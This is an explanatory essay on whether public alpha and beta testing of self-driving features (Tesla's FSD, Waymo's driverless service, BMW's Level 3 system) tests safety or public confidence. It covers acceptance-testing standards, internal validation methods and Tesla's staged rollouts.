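# Alpha and beta testing of self-driving features on public roads: does it test safety or public confidence?

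## What alpha, beta and acceptance tests are, and what changes when the product is a car

Alpha and beta tests are stages in which a software developer tries out a new version on some people before releasing it to everyone. In an alpha test, the developer's own staff use the version. In a beta test, a limited number of outside users do, and their reports and data go back to the developer. Companies that write driving software have adopted this practice. Employees and paid test drivers get a new version first, then selected customers or riders, then the wider public, often through an over-the-air update, which delivers software to the vehicle wirelessly. The best-known example is Full Self-Driving (FSD), made by the American electric-car company Tesla, which had "Beta" in the product's name from 2020 to 2024. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the customer has to watch the road and take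 over when the software makes a mistake.

Beta tests of photo apps draw few objections, but beta tests of self-driving features on public roads are contested, and people disagree even about their purpose. Defenders hold that customers on real roads find faults that no other method finds. Critics reply that pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to take part. Others suspect that a public beta measures people's trust in the product more than its safety.

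### What the testing profession means by the words

The acceptance test is the least familiar of these terms and matters most to this dispute. A joint vocabulary of software engineering from three standards organisations (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017) defines acceptance testing as testing whether a system meets its acceptance criteria, so that the customer can decide whether to take it. These criteria are the conditions the system must meet before "a user, customer, or other authorized entity" accepts it.

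The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which writes the syllabuses for testers' professional certificates, is stricter about form. Its *Certified Tester Specialist Syllabus Foundation Level Acceptance Testing* (2019) requires a criterion to be measurable and to be a statement that is either true or false. "The car completes 1,000 passes through these 20 roundabouts without the test driver taking control" would qualify, but "The car handles roundabouts well" would not. Engineers could still argue about whether 1,000 passes are enough, but not about whether the car completed them. For driving software, the criterion also has to be set before the results come in, since a developer who sets it afterwards can always choose one that the car has already met.

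ISO/IEC/IEEE define alpha testing as the first stage of testing, before the product is considered ready for commercial use, and often only people inside the developing organisation take part. Beta testing is the second stage, "when a product is in limited production use", often at a customer's site. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019) defines alpha testing differently, as testing on the developer's premises by customers, operators or an independent test team. The ISO definition fits cars better, since in a car alpha test the developer's staff or paid test drivers try a version before any outside customer has it.

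ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the successor to that syllabus, lists alpha and beta tests among the main forms of acceptance testing, alongside contractual and regulatory tests. Yet in the specialist syllabus, ISTQB warns developers not to rely on a beta alone, because it is "not systematic or measurable". Beta testers follow no set procedure, usually record only the problems they report, and may not test every requirement between them. But they put the product to real use in many real configurations, which can expose defects that every earlier test missed.

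So a beta test can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for, but a lack of reported faults doesn't prove much. This is less of a problem with cars, because a car can log its own behaviour and send the data to the manufacturer whether or not the driver files a report. Customers still decide where, when and in what weather they drive.

### Requirements, real use and acceptance by users

These tests check separate things that tend to be confused because of the word "acceptance": whether the product meets its written requirements; whether it works in real use, including in situations the requirements don't cover; and whether users accept it in the everyday sense that they want it and keep it switched on.

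A feature that has to stop at red lights could pass every test its engineers devised and still miss a light with the low sun directly behind it, because no one had included that case. Or it could stop every time, but so abruptly that customers turn it off. The awkward combination is a feature that customers love but that occasionally fails dangerously. Suppose it makes one serious error every 100,000 miles. A customer who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter that error about once every eight years. Most customers would sincerely tell the company they were satisfied, because they had never seen the error.

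Tesla's critics were not the first to link beta tests with confidence. In its 2019 foundation syllabus, ISTQB gives alpha and beta tests two aims. They should build confidence among customers that they can use the system in everyday conditions "with minimum difficulty, cost, and risk", and detect defects that depend on the conditions of use, especially conditions that the developer finds hard to reproduce. ISTQB adds that finding defects is often not an objective of acceptance testing, and that a large number of them at this stage may count as a major risk to the project. That makes sense for an accounting package, which should be nearly finished by then, but less sense for a car whose developer publicly justifies the beta by saying that real roads will reveal what is wrong. A company can also use a beta to build confidence without measuring that confidence or learning anything about the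 product or the public.

### Who is driving during the test

A customer's responsibilities in a beta test depend on the level of automation. SAE International, a society of engineers, sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5. The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the software handles steering and speed together, but the human must supervise constantly. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the levels, says the human is still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". At Level 3, the software drives in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the human takes over on request. A Level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, never needs a human to take over within its limits, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),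 describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

In a Level 2 beta, then, the customer is a user of the product and also its main safety measure. If the software heads for a barrier and the customer does not react, the customer was the driver. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi cannot play that part. Before a company takes the human out of the driver's seat, it needs grounds to believe that the system can manage without one, and it cannot point to the rider's inattention afterwards. Both companies may call their early users beta testers, though the riders are trying out a service and the Tesla owners are supervising a machine. (The levels describe who performs the driving task. Legal liability is a matter for courts and legislatures, and does not follow automatically from the number.)

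Unfinished software blurs this boundary, because an automated driving system that a human supervises during testing behaves much like driver assistance. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith therefore distinguishes what a developer hopes its system will eventually do from what the developer assumes it can do now. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, Smith (2021) argued that FSD functions as driver assistance but aspires to be an automated driving system. He also pointed to later editions of SAE's standard, under which it is incorrect to classify a feature as driver assistance merely because on-road testing requires a supervising driver. Tesla told California's motor vehicle department that FSD was Level 2, a classification that, if it stands, keeps FSD outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles.

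The aspirational reading seems to better explain why Tesla released the software to those customers, while the functional reading seems to better describe what they had to do. Releasing a Level 2 beta of a product intended to reach Level 4 gives a test driver's work to people who mainly want to get home.

### What changes when the product is a car

The standard definitions assume that a software failure wastes time or money. ISTQB recommends beta tests partly because fixing faults early saves a company from expensive hotfixes and recalls. But a fault in driving software can kill someone before the company learns of it.

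On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X was following another car on a highway in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver-assistance system, in control. According to federal investigators' findings quoted in *Ethical Implications* (Vincent, 2018), a student paper on software engineering ethics, the car steered left, accelerated to 70.8 miles per hour and struck a divider without braking or swerving. The driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla responded that Huang had a clear view for about five seconds and 150 metres but took no action. A month before the crash, Tesla had begun beta-testing an update that kept the car centred in its lane, and Vincent repeats the charge that this update centred the car between two diverging lanes. The quoted findings describe how the car moved but do not trace the movement to the update, so the charge is best read as a plausible explanation. Whether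 or not the update was responsible, the crash involved both a serious software error and a driver who did not correct it, and the later argument concerns both.

Beta software in a car also puts people at risk who never agreed to test it. When a beta version of a word processor destroys a document, the person who loses the work chose to install the software. A cyclist beside a car running beta software made no such choice and probably cannot tell which software the car is running. The terms used to define acceptance testing do not obviously cover the cyclist, who is neither a user nor a customer and, in most cases, is not represented by any "authorized entity" when a company decides that a version is ready.

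Any change to software can break something that used to work, even a change that correctly repairs a known fault. Testers therefore repeat tests after a change to check for unwanted effects, which is called regression testing. ISTQB points out that these effects can appear in the altered component, in other components or in connected systems. A company that sends its cars new driving software every few weeks always faces this problem. If its customers drive ten million miles while it issues ten versions, no single version has been driven ten million miles, and how far the record of the old versions supports the newest one depends on how much changed. In a related point about regulation, Smith observes that over-the-air updates and beta releases have blurred the line between testing a vehicle and deploying it.

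More testing before release reduces these problems but does not remove them. The general software-testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), starts from the premise that nobody can test everything, so testers choose samples according to risk. Roads present more combinations of weather, layout and human behaviour than any test team can try, so some risk will remain when the first customer uses the software. This is true of every way of releasing driving software, so it cannot by itself justify any particular one.

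### The word "beta" on cars, 2015 to 2024

Tesla released the first version of Autopilot to customers on 14 October 2015 and described its automatic steering as a beta feature. Drivers had to tick a box acknowledging that it was a beta before they could use it. Vincent cites a press report that other carmakers, from BMW to Cadillac, refused to beta-test such technology on the public, and objects that Tesla was charging customers to test unfinished software.

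In *Tesla's use of the phrase "beta test"*, written around May 2019 after a lawsuit over Autopilot, Brad Templeton objected instead that "beta" was the wrong word. Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had worked on Google's early self-driving car project, described an ordinary beta as the trial of an almost-finished product on a limited number of users. Beta users usually do not pay. They agree to report problems promptly, deliberately try to make the product fail, and do not use it for anything on which a life depends. Autopilot matched almost none of this. Templeton suspected that most Tesla customers bought it, and it had recently become part of the price of the car. Tesla did learn from bug reports and from data that the cars sent back, as every software company does after release. Templeton recognised one real beta at Tesla, the "early access" programme, which gave some features to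 a limited number of customers.

Templeton thought Tesla used the word "beta" to warn drivers that the system would crash if they did not watch it, and to give itself a defence in court, since someone who has agreed to be a beta tester can hardly claim that nobody mentioned bugs. Templeton inferred these motives, and the point about usage is stronger because it does not depend on them. Google also kept the beta label on Gmail for years, even when it had what Templeton put at hundreds of millions of users.

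FSD Beta, which Tesla began giving to a small group of customers in 2020, was at first much closer to the ordinary meaning of a beta test. Tesla chose the participants and warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the public beta by arguing that internal testers could not cover every combination of hardware and conditions. Smith concluded from these facts at the end of 2021 that Tesla was using selected customers to test a system under development. That description fitted less well as Tesla widened access in stages to everyone who had paid for the feature. In 2024 the company dropped "Beta" and renamed the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

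The name used to describe the state of the software and now describes the driver's duty. FSD (Supervised) is still Level 2, and the customer still has to catch its mistakes. Whether a release is a beta test therefore depends on what the company does with it: how many people get it, whether it is a final version, and whether their reports and data go back to the developer.

### Testing safety and testing confidence

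Looking at what a company does also helps answer whether public trials of driving software test safety or public confidence. Testing safety means producing evidence that could show a feature to be too dangerous. Some possible result, such as a rate of serious errors above a limit set beforehand, has to count against the feature, and the company has to collect data that would reveal it. Miles without a crash do not count as a safety test if no number of crashes would have changed the company's decision.

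Testing public confidence means finding out whether people will buy a feature, use it and tolerate it, including people who encounter it only as pedestrians. The evidence includes sales, how often drivers switch the feature on, how many stop using it after a fright, and whether a town protests. A company can legitimately want to know these things, but they are poor evidence about danger, since people can avoid a safe feature or come to like a hazardous one.

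A single release can test both safety and public confidence, and the same data can serve both purposes. A driver may take control because the car was about to hit something, or merely because the driver was nervous. A company that counts these takeovers without separating them by cause is measuring a mixture of safety and confidence. Evaluating any public beta requires knowing which kind of result the company is collecting and whether a bad one would stop the release.

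## How companies test driving software internally before release

Developers test each new version of their driving software before any customer uses it, which gives them the first chance to stop a bad release. Most use computer simulation, rigs that connect the software to real vehicle hardware, closed tracks, and public roads with paid drivers. They differ more in the standards a version must meet in these tests and in how much they disclose about those standards.

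*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. They ranged from a tester with two years in the field to a chief engineer with twelve, and each talked for about an hour about how their company tests and where its tests fall short. The researchers recruited seven of them through their own contacts, and none of the nine was based in the United States. The researchers did not watch any tests or inspect any records, so the study is a good guide to the problems practitioners recognise, but not to how common each practice is.

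### From simulation to public roads

When engineers change how the software reacts to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a double-parked van, they normally try the change in simulation first, because it is cheap and nobody can get hurt. They can run the scene thousands of times while varying the pedestrian's speed, the van's position and the light. When the simulated car hits the pedestrian, they can usually trace which part of the software went wrong.

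But a simulator contains only what people put into it. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that simulated sensors, reflections and shadows can differ from real ones. A simulator can be good enough to test whether a car brakes in time after detecting a pedestrian, but useless for testing whether it detects the pedestrian.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project and runs driverless taxis in American cities, avoids part of this problem by replaying real sensor data. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Staff act out a near miss on a closed track, using mannequins where a person would be at risk, and record what the car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) pick up. Engineers then test each new version of the software on the same recording, and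 can shift the other car or the pedestrian to make a collision harder to avoid. When a scene is too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as a high-speed conflict or a light-rail crossing, Waymo generates the sensor data artificially. It also slows each part of the simulated software to roughly its slowest speed on the road (the 95th percentile of measured times), because the simulated car would otherwise react faster than the real one.

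Hardware-in-the-loop rigs test for such delays directly. Engineers connect the car's actual computer, and sometimes its brake and steering controls, to a simulated road. A rig can expose a message that arrives late, or a neural network that behaves differently after engineers have compressed it to fit the vehicle's computer, a problem one interviewee described. Waymo (2020) uses rigs to check its duplicate brakes and steering, because a driverless car must detect a partial system failure and still stop safely. But pedestrians on a rig are as artificial as those in a simulator. Kusano and colleagues cite the lack of realistic sensor data, cost and time as reasons for leaving rigs out of Waymo's collision test.

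Tests on a proving ground use a real car with real sensors and real objects, but each run takes time and staff, so no company can repeat thousands of scenes for every software version. Waymo uses the track partly to check its simulator. Before it starts driverless service in a new area, it repeats about 70 scenes on a track with the same software that it has just simulated. A specialist sits behind the wheel but does not intervene, even if the car is going to hit a mannequin. The simulator passes if it predicted at least as many collisions as happened on the track, and if in most scenes the simulated car was level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. Errors in that direction are safer because they make the software look worse than it is. The procedure works only with soft targets, so it supports the simulator's predictions about pedestrians and cyclists better than those about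 a car that runs a red light at speed.

Testing on public roads exposes the whole system to situations that nobody had thought to stage. When Waymo enters a new area, people first drive the cars by hand. The software then drives under the supervision of a trained operator, and Waymo considers driverless trips only after that. While preparing to launch in San Francisco, Waymo's engineers found that the cars encountered groups of more than 20 pedestrians 50 times as often as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. They added test scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd, or jumps from the back of a delivery truck into the car's path.

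Road testing is slow and expensive, and a particular hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, may not occur for months. When a safety driver brakes, testers also can't see whether the software was about to do the same. Waymo therefore simulates what would have happened after each takeover if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts every real contact, however minor, together with every contact these simulations predicted. This method can identify possible collisions without anyone being hit, but its results depend on assumptions about what other people would have done.

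When a version makes a mistake on the road, engineers recreate the scene in the simulator and start again. Some faults never reach the simulator because they appear once and nobody can reproduce them. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed knew of no general solution to this problem.

### When testing is enough

Engineers can always run more tests, so someone has to decide when to stop. One engineering manager in the interview study compares the results with requirements the company set before the test campaign began, which is similar to the acceptance test that professional testers describe. Other interviewees look at how many of the relevant scenarios they have covered, or whether the car keeps behaving as expected as it drives more miles.

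One senior engineer described a phased release with mileage targets along the way, though Song and colleagues give no figures. A mileage target is clear, but it measures how much testing took place, so a company also needs a rule for how well the car must perform over those miles. Another participant said it was hard to tell how much road data would be enough to show that a system is mature.

When measurements are inconclusive, engineers rely on experience. Two of the nine described doing so, and two mentioned constraints on time and resources, which can force a team to accept a known limitation. Engineering judgement is useful because an experienced engineer may notice, for example, that a car passed every scene but braked oddly late in most of them. However, it is hard to audit, and the engineer may be under pressure to meet a launch date.

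Song and colleagues conclude that no single rule determines when testing is sufficient. Their interviewees had concrete remedies for missing scenarios and unrealistic simulators, but none for deciding what "safe enough" means. One thought that decision may involve ethical and legal judgement as well as engineering. Nine interviewees cannot represent every company, but at least one would probably have mentioned a common industry rule if there were one.

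### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves a software version for driverless service.

Three of them concern the engineering of the system: whether engineers have analysed what could go wrong and dealt with it, whether an attacker could get in, and whether the requirements have passed their tests. Six concern driving behaviour. Two of these involve predicting collisions, and Waymo works them out in the most detail. The other four cover blocking traffic or getting stranded, obeying the rules of the road, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations with a high potential for injury. The remaining three deal with problems as people find them. Staff rate each bug by the worst plausible harm it could do. Risks that stay above "very low"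 after engineers have tried to reduce them go on a list with deadlines. A monitoring team reviews problems from cars already in service, which can lead Waymo to suspend all or part of the service.

Several of these criteria check whether staff have finished a piece of work and do not directly measure how the car drives. That is reasonable for something like cybersecurity, because a car could drive safely for any number of miles without revealing a weakness that nobody has yet attacked.

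#### Collision avoidance against an attentive driver

In its collision avoidance test, Waymo compares its software with a mathematical model of an attentive human driver in scenes where another road user does something sudden and dangerous. The model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and its reaction times come from data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. For each scene, Waymo works out what would happen if the model braked, swerved left or swerved right, and keeps the best result, although a real driver would have to choose one.

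The model is a demanding benchmark because no real driver is attentive all the time. Waymo's researchers also put it into reconstructions of fatal crashes, in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's action. There, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

The scene with the van belongs to a group of similar scenes, and Waymo runs both the software and the model through the whole group. In the version that Kusano and colleagues describe, the software must at least match the model on both collisions and serious injury events. An event counts as serious if the predicted chance of a serious injury is at least 10% for an adult pedestrian or 1.5% for a child. Suppose that in 200 scenes the model hits the pedestrian 30 times, with 8 serious events, and the software hits the pedestrian 24 times, with 10 serious events. The software fails because it has more serious events,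 even though it has fewer collisions.

Waymo applies the rule to each group, and also to all vehicle scenes combined and all pedestrian and cyclist scenes combined. This prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists. Waymo also gives the model a faster reaction time in scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those scenes harder to pass. But within a group, the software can do worse than the model in one scene and make up for it in another. The 2025 paper describes minimum passing scores that vary between groups but does not list them, so readers cannot tell whether Waymo still requires the software to match the model in every group.

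The test has deliberate gaps. It covers only conflicts that other people start, and it assumes that all the car's equipment is working. If the car brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian, Waymo does not estimate in this test whether the driver behind would hit the car. Waymo also does not weight the scenes by how often they occur on real roads, so a good score cannot be converted into a crash rate.

#### Predicted collisions against human drivers

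Waymo estimates the crash rate separately. It combines collisions from testing and earlier service with collisions predicted by simulating takeovers and near misses, then calculates a rate per million miles for each level of severity. It compares these rates with those of human drivers, adjusted to make the comparison fair.

Suppose test drivers cover two million miles with a new version. The car touches something 3 times, and the drivers take over 300 times. In simulation, 9 of those takeovers appear to have prevented a contact. The predicted rate is then 12 contacts in two million miles, or 6 per million. If human drivers on similar roads had 8 per million, the new version would look better than human drivers. But three-quarters of its predicted contacts would come from simulation, and the human figure is also unreliable because crash databases miss some kinds of collision.

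Reviewers consider how confident they are in the difference, whether the version does worse than earlier ones, and how it handles particular kinds of encounter. They also use data from earlier versions that behave similarly enough to be relevant. This is practical because no single version has driven many miles, but it leaves Waymo to judge which versions are similar enough.

### Who approves a version at Waymo

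Each test method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides whether to release the new version and can limit how widely it drives at first. In 2020, Waymo described this board as a group of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams.

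The board approves both the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, as a proper acceptance test requires. But the board has no fixed formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues call the combination "qualitative" and explain that no criterion outranks the others. A single failing indicator rarely makes the risk unacceptable, although single events have blocked releases.

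The paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but must first discuss more precisely what to measure. That may be right, but the published criteria are incomplete without targets. No one can judge whether "collision rates compare well with a human benchmark" is true until someone specifies the benchmark and the margin. Waymo's board presumably has those numbers, but they are not public.

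### BMW's risk calculation

The German carmaker BMW used a more explicit rule for Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, express it as an inequality:

k × λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the average number of injuries per hour of driving, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. With k = 2, for example, the system would have to cause less than half as many injuries per hour as human drivers. The rule applies separately to injuries of any kind, to severe or fatal injuries, and to deaths. It excludes crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

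The paper gives an example with illustrative figures. Human driving results in 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Another vehicle partly blocks the car's lane about once every 50 hours, and simulation puts the chance of a severe or fatal injury in each encounter at 5.6 in 100,000. Dividing that chance by 50 hours gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour from this situation alone. That is seven times the human rate for all situations combined, so the design fails.

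The engineers in the example then find that the cause is mostly the car's speed. If they lowered the system's maximum speed, drivers could seldom use it, so they instead limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in the next lane, and they repeat the calculation. Waymo's collision avoidance test could not produce this kind of result because, unlike BMW's method, it does not weight each situation by how often it occurs.

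BMW's method also requires much less driving than waiting for crashes would. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian whenever at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. A cautious statistical estimate puts their failure probabilities at p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently of one another, the probability that at least two fail together is

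p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, engineers would need roughly 100,000 successful stops without a failure.

The saving depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. In the blocked-lane example, all three sensors have shorter detection distances at higher speeds, so they tend to perform badly at the same time. Werling and colleagues include such dependencies in the full method, but engineers have to know about a dependency before they can model it. They also recommend restricting developers' access to the final validation data, so that nobody tunes the system to pass, even by accident.

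Driver assistance has to meet a much lower standard in this framework. At Level 2, a human driver can correct most errors, so engineers mainly have to prevent those that would overwhelm the driver, such as a violent jerk of the steering wheel. For a lane-keeping feature, Werling and colleagues give the example of one failure every 1,000 hours, a rate that a developer can check on the road. By this logic, the developer of a Level 2 product such as Tesla's FSD can release software that makes mistakes fairly often, as long as customers reliably catch them.

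### Tesla's employees and paid test drivers

Tesla usually gives a new FSD build to employees before customers get it. It also has an internal fleet whose paid drivers sometimes use versions that customers do not have, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver*. Much of what the public knows about these drivers' work comes from Business Insider's October 2024 investigation of a group called Project Rodeo. The reporters interviewed nine current and former test drivers and three engineers, most of whom asked for anonymity.

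*Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) describes several teams within the group. The "golden manual" team followed the rules of the road and used no driver assistance. The "critical intervention" team let the software continue after a mistake and took over only to prevent a crash. Some drivers said that Tesla had trained them to wait as long as possible. "My training was to wait until the wheels touched the white line," said John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst. Drivers described holding back while their cars ran red lights and swerved into other lanes.

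One former tester recalled braking only after the car came within three feet of a cyclist, who jumped off the bike in terror. The trainer called the late reaction "perfect". None of the drivers interviewed had been in a crash on the job.

A former engineer explained that drivers delay taking over because, if they intervene too early, engineers can't see what the software was going to do. Waymo handles this problem by simulating what follows a takeover. Letting the car continue shows what it actually does, which is an advantage for anyone who distrusts the simulator, but it exposes a real cyclist to a risk that could have been tested with a mannequin. Waymo reportedly has a team that does similar work in closed environments with dummies.

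Neither Electrek nor Braga reports a reply from Tesla. The interviews cannot show how many of Tesla's test drivers worked this way, or whether the company still trains them to do so. But three members of the critical intervention team and five other drivers described the same purpose, so the practice is unlikely to be explained by one overzealous supervisor.

The practice also affects what Tesla's intervention counts would mean. A team that takes over only to prevent a crash will record few interventions, even if the car runs many red lights. A cautious driver using the same software would record many more, and a company that used these counts to decide on a release would have to allow for the difference.

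Internal testing at Tesla can also come after customer use. According to a former employee who spoke to The Information, Tesla's engineers noticed that customers in San Francisco's Sunset District were frequently taking control, in an area where the cars often hesitated over left turns. Tesla sent dozens of test drivers there and gave them quick software updates. In that case customers found the fault and paid testers worked on the repair, which reverses the usual order of alpha and beta. (Former workers who labelled video from customers' cars also told Reuters, as TechSpot relates, that they had often seen the system fail.)

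### What outsiders can check

Once a version is on sale, anyone can drive it and count the mistakes. AMCI Testing did this with two releases of Tesla's FSD 12.5. According to International Business Times' *Tesla's 'Full Self Driving' Cars Need Humans To Constantly Stop Them*, its drivers stepped in more than 75 times in just over 1,000 miles, or about once every 13 miles. A count made after release can't show whether Tesla already knew about the mistakes or how many it had decided to accept.

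Outsiders can also examine Waymo's and BMW's methods. They can question the choice of an attentive driver as the benchmark, or object that Waymo's collision test leaves out the driver behind. But they cannot confirm that a particular version passed. In 2020, Waymo described the specific scenarios and metrics of its collision test as proprietary. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds its safety case, the structured argument that its service is acceptably safe, but describes itself as "a methods paper, not a results paper". BMW's published numbers are illustrative, although its system did go through regulatory approval.

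Comparing companies is even harder. One practitioner in the 2026 interview study said that developers rarely share comparable performance results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. A cyclist cannot find out how narrowly the software in a nearby car passed its internal tests.

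## How customer betas and staged rollouts are run

Once a version passes internal tests, the developer decides who gets it next and how long to watch those cars before releasing it more widely. In a staged rollout, each group is larger than the last, and the developer can stop between steps if something goes wrong. Tesla releases FSD this way to cars that customers own and drive wherever they like. Waymo owns its taxis, so it can also choose which streets they use and take them off one kind of road while they keep working on others.

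### The first users of FSD Beta

Tesla first released FSD Beta to customers in October 2020. These customers belonged to its early-access programme, and the software added automatic steering on city streets, according to Hetzner (2021), in *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month*. The next month, Tesla sent the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a list of things the software could not recognise or respond to. The list, quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous*, included road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. So the first users had to compensate for many known faults while looking for unknown ones.

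Most of these users worked for Tesla. According to The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To "Remain Largely Unchanged"*, the company told the DMV in December 2020 that it had just added 88 people, 25 of them from outside the company. Tesla phoned each outsider, described how the car would behave and checked that they understood they were still the driver. It also told the DMV that the finished product would remain Level 2. On that basis, Tesla reported no disengagements for 2020 under the state's rules for autonomous test vehicles, although people were using the feature on California streets.

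California DMV officials (2021) recorded the most exact figures during a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021. The pilot then had 824 cars in 37 states, 753 driven by employees and 71 by other people. Together they had covered just over 153,000 miles with the feature on, or about 186 miles per car, though some drivers had joined only recently. The programme was mostly an alpha test with a small beta, since employees drove about nine in ten of the cars.

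Tesla planned to double the pilot to about 1,600 cars that same week. It took referrals from existing participants and screened newcomers using insurance data on how their cars had been driven. Because so many people were joining at once, it stopped phoning each of them and began making a video instead. Tesla's staff said that any further expansion would have to be "aligned with Elon Musk". Musk had already announced on Twitter that the next group would be ten times larger. The officials' notes contain no error rate or mileage that the software had to reach before the pilot could expand.

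According to the same notes, participants could send feedback by email or letter, but most of the detail came from the cars. Tesla tracked each failure and each time the feature switched off, and collected video of the event. Staff then labelled and sorted the clips so that engineers could work on the faults. But something has to trigger the recording, so a mistake that neither the driver nor the car detects may leave no clip.

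### The Safety Score and the wide release

Early in September 2021, Musk aimed to offer the beta to all American owners within the month, but Tesla made them qualify first. Owners requested the software by pressing a button on the car's screen, and the car then scored their driving for at least a week. About 2,000 drivers had the beta at that point, according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

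The Safety Score had five components:

- forward collision warnings per 1,000 miles
- hard braking
- aggressive turning
- following the car in front too closely
- forced disengagements, when the car switches off its driver assistance because the driver isn't paying attention

Tesla's published formula combined these into a predicted number of collisions per million miles and converted that into a score out of 100. In the first version, one forced disengagement raised the predicted collision rate by about 32% and cut a perfect daily score to about 95. Tesla said most drivers would score around 80 but did not announce a pass mark. In October it began the rollout with drivers who had scored 100, then lowered the required score in steps over the following months.

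Four of the score's five components measure how somebody drives by hand. This is useful because a person who tailgates and brakes late will probably also be late to correct the software. But the score contains little about how well applicants would supervise software that usually drives correctly. Only forced disengagements measure this directly, and somebody who had never used Tesla's driver assistance could not have had any. Applicants also knew that the car was scoring them, so they could drive more gently than usual for a week.

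Musk said in March 2021 that Tesla had taken the software away from drivers who did not pay enough attention to the road. Later versions automated this. The car warns a driver who looks away, and if the warnings have no effect, it switches the feature off and records a strike. After several strikes, the driver temporarily loses the feature.

In November 2022 Tesla dropped the score as an entry requirement and offered the beta to every customer in North America who had paid for it, about 400,000 people by the company's count. By early 2023 Musk was saying that the fleet drove roughly a million miles a day with the software on, a figure The Deep Dive also reports. At that rate, the fleet would cover the total mileage of the March 2021 pilot in less than four hours.

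### Employees, early access, then waves

After employees try a new version, Tesla now usually gives it to an early-access group and then to ordinary owners in waves. The early-access group consists of influencers and drivers with high Safety Scores, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 'Lite' rollout to HW3 cars*, so Tesla still uses the score to help decide who goes first.

The waves vary widely in size. When Tesla was preparing version 12.1 in late 2023, an account that tracks its software releases estimated the first wave at 16,500 to 20,000 cars, all covered by non-disclosure terms, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati. Version 14 started more cautiously in October 2025. Tesla kept it within the early-access group for nearly two weeks, according to Teslarati's *Tesla widens rollout of new Full Self-Driving suite to more owners*. When ordinary owners began to receive it,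 two services that track Tesla software found the new build on about 0.4% of the fleet, as Tesla Oracle's *General Tesla owners start getting the FSD v14.1.3 (2025.32.8.15) update* noted. Early-access drivers had started with 14.1, but ordinary owners got 14.1.3, which had been on the road for only part of those two weeks.

Version 14.3 rolled out faster. Quartz reported that employees were testing it and that Musk expected a wider release by the end of the week. TeslaMagz's *Tesla teases V15 update with 10x larger unsupervised AI system* reports that it reached early-access users in April 2026 and began going to other owners within the same week. That pace may have been reasonable if the changes were small or the internal results were good. But Tesla does not publish what a version has to achieve before it goes to the next group of users, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the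 faster rollout was justified.

At the end of June 2026, Tesla started sending version 14 Lite to cars with its older Hardware 3 computer. These cars had been on version 12.6 since early 2025, and Electrek puts their number at about 4 million. Early-access drivers got the update first, and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the wider release would follow over the next few weeks.

Tesla released version 15 of FSD, the newest, to its first customers on 21 November 2026 and planned a wider release for December (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). Its changes include a driver-monitoring system that works when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses (Anderson, 2026, *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game*). Tesla also says that version 15 is 25 times better on critical interventions, when a human has to step in to prevent something serious.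 Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, notes that Tesla does not give the starting figure or the driving conditions, without which the multiple means little.

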